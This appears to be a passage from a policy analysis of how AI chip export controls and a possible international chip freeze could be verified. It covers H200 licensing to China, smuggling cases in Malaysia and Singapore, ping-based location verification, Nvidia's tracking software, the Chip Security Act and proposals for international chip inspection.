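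On 19 November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 of them on 21 applications by 11 May. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The Insider's *WP*, citing the Washington Post, reports that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, which would leave about 300,000 for AMD if both figures cover the same approvals.

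Deliveries were far smaller, with none by May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia then sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At about US$27,000 each, the price Reuters's sources gave in December 2025, that would be at most 89,000 H200s, or 15 per cent of the Nvidia chips licensed by May.

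Chinese restrictions fit the timing of Nvidia's sales well. Buyers had American licences by May, but Nvidia sold very little until Beijing began granting its own permits in the summer. In August, Nvidia told investors it was assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China that quarter, so the sales that followed exceeded its forecast. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Bessent's explanation, a lack of Chinese orders, is hard to reconcile with the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by December 2025 or with the tripling of server prices inside China. It makes more sense if he meant that Beijing had discouraged companies from ordering.

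American procedures caused some of the delay, mainly before the summer. In December 2025 Nvidia hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Nvidia later complained that licensing had taken more than six months. The chips also had to go through an American laboratory and incurred a 25 per cent tariff.

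A licence also permits exporters to ship but doesn't require them to. When Congress released similar records about the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2021, the Commerce Department replied that exporters use only about half of their licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Licences generally last four years, so deliveries in July would have fallen short of approvals in May even if Beijing had let in every chip. Some of the demand may not have been genuine either. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, says that two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, are fake.

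A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation. Nvidia had stopped making H200s because China had effectively banned them, and it was restarting production in March, but it already had about 700,000 in stock. That was more than BIS had licensed by May, although Nvidia may have promised some of that stock to customers elsewhere.

The figure of 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November, which comes from two unnamed people, is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At US$27,000 each, they would be worth about US$16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Kessler's "minimal exports" in July should have included anything sent there. Almost the whole stockpile would therefore have had to arrive in less than four months.

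BIS approved more buyers after May, and Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong without yet recording them as sold. The sources may also have been wrong. If the stockpile was real, Chinese customs was holding back most of the licensed Nvidia chips at the border. If the sales figure better reflects how many chips shipped, most had never left the supplier, and Beijing kept them out largely by telling companies not to buy. Chinese policy is probably the main reason the chips stayed out in either case, but customs officers may have turned back very few shipments.

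### Malaysia's permits for departing chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit. Traders have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

The permit requirement makes a violation easier to prove. Without it, a Malaysian officer who found H200 servers at an airport would have to show that they were going to a forbidden buyer. Now he can stop them, wherever they are going, if nobody has applied for a permit. He is also enforcing Malaysian law, so he does not need to decide whether the trader has broken an American rule.

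But a smuggler can choose not to apply for a permit, so the ministry's counts of permits granted and refused cover only traders who were willing to ask, just as the import declarations at Manpo covered only the trains that North Korea was willing to show. The rule also applies only to chips leaving Malaysia, so it does not create a list of those already there.

The permit also does not cover renting. In the Megaspeed case, Singaporean investigators suspect that some or all of the servers went from Malaysia to China, according to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*. The New York Times, however, reported that the servers stayed in Malaysian data centres, which rented them to Chinese users. An export register with no entry for these servers would be consistent with both accounts.

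Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to *The Nvidia Affair*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. If the law gave inspectors access to the buildings and customer lists, they could find out which account was true.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have charged traders with fraud. In February 2025 police and customs officers raided more than 20 places, arrested nine people and charged three of them (Fortune, 2025). The next month, prosecutors told a court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). The servers had gone to Malaysia. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off rather than a customs search (Chua, *Nvidia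 chips case*, 2026).

By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four people and four companies, and the authorities had seized S$56 million (about US$43 million) in assets. The police allege that in 2023 and 2024 three of the defendants told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a company in the Aperia group would be the end user. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, faces 11 charges, including money laundering linked to a house he allegedly bought with more than S$38 million of the proceeds. Wei and three of the companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers want the authorities to consider how much the regulations were changing at the time.

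On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies. They allege that the two companies obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total would be more than 7,300. The average transaction would have been about 22 servers, an ordinary order for a small data centre that would not have looked suspicious by itself.

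Convicting all the defendants would establish that they lied to suppliers, but not that the servers reached China. The Singapore police need records from other countries to trace servers abroad. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help in the Megaspeed case, and a person with knowledge of the investigation told CBS News that Washington was "not forthcoming".

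American officials have not publicly explained why. They may have wanted to protect their criminal case over Super Micro's servers, which was not public until March 2026. Singapore's digital minister discussed Megaspeed with the US deputy secretary of state in Washington on 12 or 13 November, and both governments promised to keep talking, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. BIS had complained for years that China would not help it check American goods, but in this case the US government was slow to answer questions from the country receiving them.

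### Reading another country's customs figures

Customs officers are good at stopping honestly declared goods. The licensed H200s had named buyers and accurate papers, so Chinese officials could keep them out by instructing import agents. Nvidia's newer B300s, which the US bars from export to China, are openly on sale at an electronics market in Shenzhen. Traders there were asking US$3 million to US$3.4 million for an eight-chip server, The Insider reports. Selling them is legal in China. The customs service may have failed to detect them at the border or let them through.

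Taking servers apart makes them harder to detect, because an officer looking for large, heavy servers could easily miss a box of parts. According to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026), The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that were dismantled abroad and then brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

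Prices give outsiders some evidence that does not depend on a customs service. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimates that a similar B300 server costs US$500,000 to US$600,000 in the United States. The buyer in Shenzhen is paying at least five times as much, which suggests that the controls make these chips scarce. But the price doesn't show how many chips have arrived, and traders say it rose by half in two months because buyers expected tighter American rules.

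A foreign government would have trouble filling the gap with official figures. China did not publish its January instruction on the H200, and its customs service and ministries did not answer Reuters's questions. Outsiders learned of the ban, the exceptions and the stockpile mainly from unnamed sources. If Chinese trade statistics had shown no H200s in August, an American official could not have told whether none had entered or the statistics did not identify them.

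Counts of charges and shipments can mislead even when they are accurate. Singapore's total rose from three people charged in February 2025 to five people and six companies in November 2026, but the alleged server deals took place between 2023 and February 2025, so the increase does not show that smuggling grew after that. According to Reuters' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia told server makers in late November 2026 to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If that report is correct, server imports into those countries will drop sharply even if their customs officers do nothing differently.

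China's strictness over the H200 is also poor evidence of how it would behave under an agreed freeze. Beijing now restricts the chip for its own reasons, but under a freeze it had accepted reluctantly, the same customs officers would answer to a government that might benefit from letting chips in. In the 1990s, the Belgrade government enforced its border closure while also, according to the CIA, evading it.

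A foreign government would learn more from serial numbers than from totals. If Nvidia listed the serial number of every H200 it sent to China and Chinese customs did the same for every one it admitted, inspectors could compare the lists, as the UN's joint office did with notices of Iraq's imports. Chips waiting in Hong Kong would appear only on Nvidia's list.

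## Checking a chip's location from a distance

A list of serial numbers records where a chip was when the list was last updated. To find out where the chip is now without travelling there, an inspector can send it a ping, a short message requesting a reply, over the internet and time the response. Researchers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, recommended it as a cheap way to catch smugglers.

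### Why a quick reply limits the distance

Suppose American officials want to know whether an H200 they licensed for Malaysia is still there. They need a server they trust, at an address they have checked, reasonably close to the chip, so they put one in Johor.

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that Nvidia built into it at the factory, and sends back the result.
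3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public certificate.

Because the number is new each time, the owner can't record a valid answer in advance. The signature ties the answer to one chip.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200t kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most half that far away:

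maximum distance = 100t kilometres

A reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. That circle includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. Hainan, the nearest part of China apart from some disputed islets, is about 1,950 kilometres from Johor, so the chip is outside China. It is probably much closer to the server than 500 kilometres, because cables bend, network equipment holds messages up and signing takes time. These delays can only make a chip look further away than it is.

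Radio signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than signals in glass fibre. A cautious inspector would therefore use 150t kilometres as the chip's maximum distance, where t is the signal's round-trip time in milliseconds.

| Round trip from Johor | Furthest the chip can be, by fibre | Furthest by any link | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
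| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |
| No reply | No limit | No limit | Yes |

A chip in Johor might take 25 milliseconds to reply when the network is busy. The server can try again, because one quick reply out of a hundred is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

Timing from several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a bound of 79 kilometres for a recent Nvidia B200 with many servers near it, and 298 kilometres for an older V100 with fewer. Either bound would be precise enough for Malaysia, but neither could distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one across the boundary in Shenzhen, the distinction that would matter most for a freeze on mainland China. Even the time the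 chip spends signing would matter there, since each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius.

Satellite positioning is far more precise, usually to between 3 and 100 metres. But the signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and IAPS notes that they can be faked with about US$200 of equipment. Internet addresses are also easy to misread. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips on addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) quotes Lava's caveat that the hardware could be elsewhere, with its traffic passing through China.

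### Slow replies and silence

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes the round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because whoever controls the machine can add delay but cannot reduce the time below what the signal needs to travel. A quick reply to a server in Malaysia therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Johor behind an overloaded connection.

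Inspectors could prove a violation if a server inside the forbidden country got a quick reply from a chip. A smuggler can easily prevent this by blocking the message.

A chip may go silent for many innocent reasons, such as hardware failure, maintenance or a cut cable. At the failure rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a site with 8,000 chips would lose about 36 a year, so an inspector should expect a few to be silent at any time. If 400 went silent on the same afternoon and stayed silent for a month, she would have good reason to visit. IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay, which may mean that somebody has moved it, though a change in the network can have the same effect.

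A regulator can partly make up for this uncertainty by requiring regular replies. It could require every chip to send a quick reply at least once every two weeks, for example, and make the owner explain any chip that did not. BIS similarly sets deadlines for host governments that delay its visits. An honest owner can usually comply by turning the chip on, so persistent silence would be more suspicious under this rule, though it would still not show where the chip was.

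### Crates, warehouses and hidden trackers

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method shows little while chips are being shipped or stored. This gap is serious because investigations have found that diversion typically happens in transit, according to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Pinging would not catch a smuggler at the airport, but it might show some weeks later that 1,000 chips sold to a Malaysian company had never replied from Malaysia. In the Super Micro case, though, the buyer could have explained the missing replies with the excuse it used for its dummy servers, that they were still waiting to be installed.

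Any H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 would have been just as invisible, so a hundred servers around the harbour could not have helped anyone work out whether there were 600,000 of them or far fewer.

American investigators have tried to follow some crates with hidden, self-powered trackers. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that officials put trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers, and sometimes inside the servers. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, Reuters' two sources said officials did this only for selected shipments already under investigation. The trackers could help build a criminal case, but a tracker in the packaging shows only where the box went, and the chips may have gone elsewhere.

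Secret trackers would also be a poor basis for an agreement. Garattoni reports in *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência* that, after the Reuters report, China's state news agency Xinhua called the American measures the reflexes of a "surveillance empire". Under a negotiated freeze, the parties could instead agree openly to put trackers or seals on declared shipments, as the observers on the Serbian border did with aid lorries, but this would not cover smuggled shipments.

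### What somebody would have to fake

To fake a quick reply from Johor, somebody would need a device in Johor that could sign as the missing chip. An ordinary computer there could receive the challenge, but without the chip's secret key it would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for a reply, and the server would measure the extra delay. The method therefore depends on keeping the key secret. If an attacker copied the key from a chip in China to a device in Johor, the server would wrongly place the chip in Malaysia. The inspectors also have to protect the server, because anyone who could secretly move it or alter its clock could change the result.

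IAPS warns that moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate delay-based checks. One means it mentions is dark fibre, which is privately used cable with little other traffic. Messages arrive sooner on such a cable than on the public internet, so an inspector who estimated distance from typical internet speeds would underestimate how far away the chip is. The 100t rule avoids this error because it is based on a perfectly straight and empty cable, but the resulting circle is larger.

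IAPS expects that combining pings with a chip registry would make faking locations on a large scale impractical for most non-state adversaries. That is reassuring for export controls aimed at resellers and shell companies, but under a freeze the adversary could be a government with its own chip engineers and intelligence services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers ping-based tracking highly feasible but allows two to four years for it. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about export controls, include it among methods that could be ready in about a year.

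### CSET's comparison of pings and visits

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five types of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms, which include pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

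This verdict is harsher than that of Avellar and Grunewald, who rated requests to return a randomly chosen chip as highly effective. The disagreement may partly reflect their different standards. Avellar and Grunewald think a check can be useful even if smugglers can beat it, whereas CSET's researchers wanted methods that BIS could accept as sufficient on their own. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

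They then compared the cost of the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

Estimates suggest that checking chips' locations remotely would cost less than sending auditors. Grunewald's private auditors would cost about US$15 million a year for a fleet the size of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, and could take six months to notice a missing chip. Transformer reports that IAPS has estimated a worldwide ping system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly US$25,000 each a year, or US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million in total. The servers could check every running chip daily, and their cost would barely rise as the number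 of chips grew, whereas auditors would have to make more visits.

This rough comparison leaves out the cost of maintaining the software and the registry, and of investigating false alarms. Estimates of server costs also vary. IAPS's 2024 report estimated that a software-only system would cost under US$1 million to set up and run for several years. A demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out, which may be cheaper than installing new ones.

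CSET's result holds across very many scenarios, but it concerns value for money. Feldgoise says that enforcement could never prevent all smuggling and that its broad aim is to detect and disrupt large rings. A government that had accepted a complete freeze might care more about the chips that both methods missed than about the price of finding the rest.

A chip that has been moved from Malaysia to China will usually stop replying to pings. A broken or unplugged chip would stop replying too, so somebody has to visit the site to find out what happened, question the staff and collect evidence for a prosecutor. The researchers want to keep physical inspections mainly for this follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald likewise suggest pinging chips continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

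### From an optional update to a condition of sale

Nvidia went from resisting remote location checks to requiring something like them in about 15 months. By December 2025 it had built a location feature and demonstrated it privately, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The feature estimated a chip's position partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

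The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. In November, Nvidia began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about smuggling the next day. According to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia said the tool would let customers prove the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them, and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

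Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but it could presumably stop selling to them.

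TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs a program on its servers to collect readings and send them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works on three generations of chip, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation. The H100 demonstration showed that attestation is possible on Hopper chips, so Nvidia may be able to add it for the H200.

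Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations during an audit. The check's reliability depends on the method. If a trusted server times a fresh, signed reply, the customer cannot shorten the delay. If the customer's own computer measures the delay and sends Nvidia a signed figure, the signature shows which chip the figure came from but not that the figure is right.

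### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn Nvidia's condition of sale into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced a matching bill. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that lawmakers acted because BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export.

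The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Besides requiring location checks, it would make chip manufacturers share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the start of December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

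The Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the Act would not necessarily require pings. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" is too weak, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The March text requires the department to impose the requirement only as far as is practicable, and allows it up to a year to do so, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

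Chipmakers have fought the bill mainly by questioning whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later supports Foster only on the point that software can estimate a chip's location. It doesn't show how well the software works when an owner tries to fake that location, because the customers using it so far have mostly chosen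 to install it.

### Kill switches, false alarms and lost customers

Nvidia publicly objected in 2025 on security grounds. After Chinese officials questioned whether its chips were safe to use, it said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which hackers could exploit, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Supporters of the bill reply that measuring a delay requires neither. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, rejects a comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American authorities to read messages, because a location check does not decrypt anything.

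The reply is correct about pings, but the fear of a kill switch has some basis. IAPS's 2024 report mentions that regulators could one day slow down or lock chips that are in forbidden places or whose location cannot be verified. A buyer in Beijing or Riyadh might reasonably ask whether the next update will make a location-reporting chip require permission to run.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking would burden honest companies with false alarms while doing little about smugglers, who could route pings through other networks or disable them. Rerouting would not defeat a check based on timing, since a detour can only lengthen the delay. Owners can disable the reply, as Hoefer says, but if nearly all honest owners reply, their effort helps inspectors by leaving far fewer silent chips to investigate.

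Hoefer's best argument is that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China, and it will reply equally quickly in either case. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but even a complete count would not show who was using them.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions and whether foreign buyers will keep trusting American technology. Avellar and Grunewald would say that technical controls can't replace enforcement, since officials still have to act on the results. The effect on trust is harder to predict. Transformer reported the argument that a tracking mandate could drive customers to Huawei, but also that Huawei remained far behind American suppliers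 in quality and scale. As long as that is true, most buyers outside China will probably accept the software if the alternative is not getting the chips.

### Could a state under a freeze trust the other side's company?

A Malaysian neocloud can accept Fleet Intelligence as part of doing business with Nvidia, but a government under a freeze would be letting an American company collect information from inside its most important data centres. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which draws on the technology site The Register, lists power use, temperature and system configuration among the readings. Power use alone could give an analyst a good idea of when a large training run began and ended.

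The operator needs only a random number, a signature and a clock to check a location, so an agreement could limit the system to those. Nvidia publishes the code of the program that customers install, and engineers in the inspected country could read it. But they could not examine the software on Nvidia's servers in the same way, and reading the program would not rule out hidden functions in the chip.

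A dishonest operator could also make a false accusation by claiming that a reply never came, although nobody can easily invent a signed reply. Both sides could guard against this by running their own servers next to one another and keeping separate logs. Anybody with the public certificates can check a signature, so neither side would have to rely on the other to verify a reply.

The governments on the other side of the agreement might not want to depend on Nvidia either. The CAIS Action Fund defends the Chip Security Act on privacy grounds, saying that companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may reassure customers, but verifying a freeze requires reports that no interested party can withhold, and this arrangement lets a company decide whether to report a problem that could lose it a large buyer.

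Researchers have looked for ways to rely less on the manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies a chip by small physical peculiarities, measured when the chip is enrolled, instead of by a key from Nvidia, and combines this with the timing of replies. This method gives weaker guarantees than attestation and works best when the host cooperates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more ambitious option, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which would pair each chip with a secure processor that both sides could trust to enforce agreed rules. Once FlexHEG existed, adding location checks would probably take less than a year, although a strong version of it could control the chip's use so well that its location would hardly matter.

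Rival states have accepted each other's inspection equipment before. The Soviet Union let Americans X-ray its missile canisters at Votkinsk after Soviet officials approved the scanner. There was only one scanner, at one gate, and experts from both countries could discuss it in person. An AI chip has billions of transistors and the manufacturer guards the design, so a similar review would take far longer and might never satisfy a suspicious government.

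Even a system that both sides trusted would do little to detect undeclared chips. In the invented country that froze its stock at 100,000 chips, all the declared chips could reply within a few milliseconds. The 1,000 smuggled H200s would show up only in the records of the reseller's country, as chips that did not reply, and only if that country had agreed to take part.

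## Proposals for an international chip inspectorate

An international inspectorate, like a system of pings, would have trouble finding undeclared chips, which are the ones it most needs to find. Several groups of researchers have still proposed ways for rival states to check each other's compliance with an agreed limit on AI. Most of these proposals would restrict how countries use AI chips instead of freezing imports, but inspectors would need to know where the chips were in either case.

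*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and divides the work into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored chips keep to the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing hidden chips. Researchers have paid most attention to the first task. Verifying an import freeze depends mainly on the other two, and is simpler in one respect because inspectors only need to know whether a chip is allowed to be there, not what it is computing.

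### A draft treaty for clusters of more than 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a complete draft treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, and fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction if companies built it with methods similar to today's. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the treaty, though the researchers accepted that neither government was worried enough to sign it in 2025.

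The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about US$500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and give a Coalition Technical Body a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, which it would then have to update at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into monitored buildings. Anyone wanting to transfer chips would have to give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch.

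Inspectors would work inside the declared data centres, continuously at first. Besides checking the chips against the register, they would use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs the operator had declared. If they still could not tell whether the chips were being used to break the rules, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off.

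To find undeclared chips, governments would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and whistleblower tips. They could then request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the building and search anyone who left. This is much faster than at Uiju, where the team needed up to two weeks.

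Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. If just one of 400 suspicious buildings held chips, inspectors choosing at random would have a one in twenty chance of finding it in 20 visits. They would therefore need good intelligence before they set out.

A challenge inspection would also require the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. With only two members, a similar rule would prevent the accused country from blocking an inspection alone.

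Scher and colleagues partly offset this veto by letting the United States and China each run its own verification effort. The Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, including raw monitoring data. Neither government would need a joint finding to know what the inspectors had seen, whereas the UN Command needed one in 1955 when it wanted a case to show its allies.

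### What the surveys would have inspectors do

Scher also co-wrote an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which explains why inspectors should follow chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so finding the biggest site may not be enough. The chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would detect undeclared chips mainly by comparing the number made with the number counted. Inspections could start immediately, whereas most of the survey's technical methods need years of research.

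In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an early working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. The first uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. The second and third use devices outside the chips to intercept data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Inspectors would visit data centres to install and protect the devices, then add up the declared computing to see whether it accounted for all the work the chips could have done.

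All three layers that rely on people could help to find undeclared data centres, and governments could start using them soon. A country could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. But whistleblower programmes and interviews would both fail if a government kept the same few hundred people loyal or frightened. The paper also deals only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A shipment of 100 chips would be too small to matter under its approach but would still violate a freeze.

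*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that verification will be difficult, for example because developers will be able to train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and because armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Inspectors would therefore have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware at small and sensitive sites. The two sides would build a shared data centre, which both had examined, to analyse the results without exposing secrets. The inspectors would measure computing work more than numbers of chips. Satellites and intelligence would show undeclared activity in outline, such as investment in chips or power supplies, but not what the machines were doing.

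Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Scher and colleagues think their system could work now, because it would put inspectors on site and switch off any chips they could not check. The two groups therefore disagree less about the technology than about how much intrusion governments would accept. A freeze that required only counting chips would avoid most of this problem at declared sites, but it would not make undeclared sites easier to find.

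### Following a chip from the factory to the rack

Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin with the manufacture of a chip's parts. An AI chip passes through several plants before anyone can use it, so inspectors could not rely on watching one gate, as the Americans could at Votkinsk. They would go to the high-bandwidth memory plants of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and to the two or three TSMC plants that probably make most AI logic dies, then follow the parts through packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also track machines from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing circuits onto chips, because the machines' locations indicate where somebody could build another advanced factory.

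Starting this early makes it harder for a packaging plant to produce unrecorded chips. Suppose each chip needs one logic die and six stacks of memory. In one week a plant receives 10,000 dies and 60,000 stacks, and ships 9,400 working chips, whose serial numbers inspectors record at the exit. The other 600 dies and 3,600 stacks should still be in the building as stock, scrap or faulty packages. If the inspectors find only 500 dies, the plant has to account for the other 100.

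After a chip leaves the plant, each company that handles it reports its serial number, and inspectors at the data centre confirm that it has arrived. The Technical Body can then calculate:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips certified as destroyed

Suppose the factories make 1 million chips in a year. Inspectors confirm 930,000 at declared sites and 55,000 in transit or storage, and certify the destruction of 10,000. That leaves 5,000 unaccounted for. The inspectors would have the serial numbers of these chips and know which company last held each one, so they could start by questioning that company. If they found any of these chips in a country under an import freeze, they would know the freeze had been violated.

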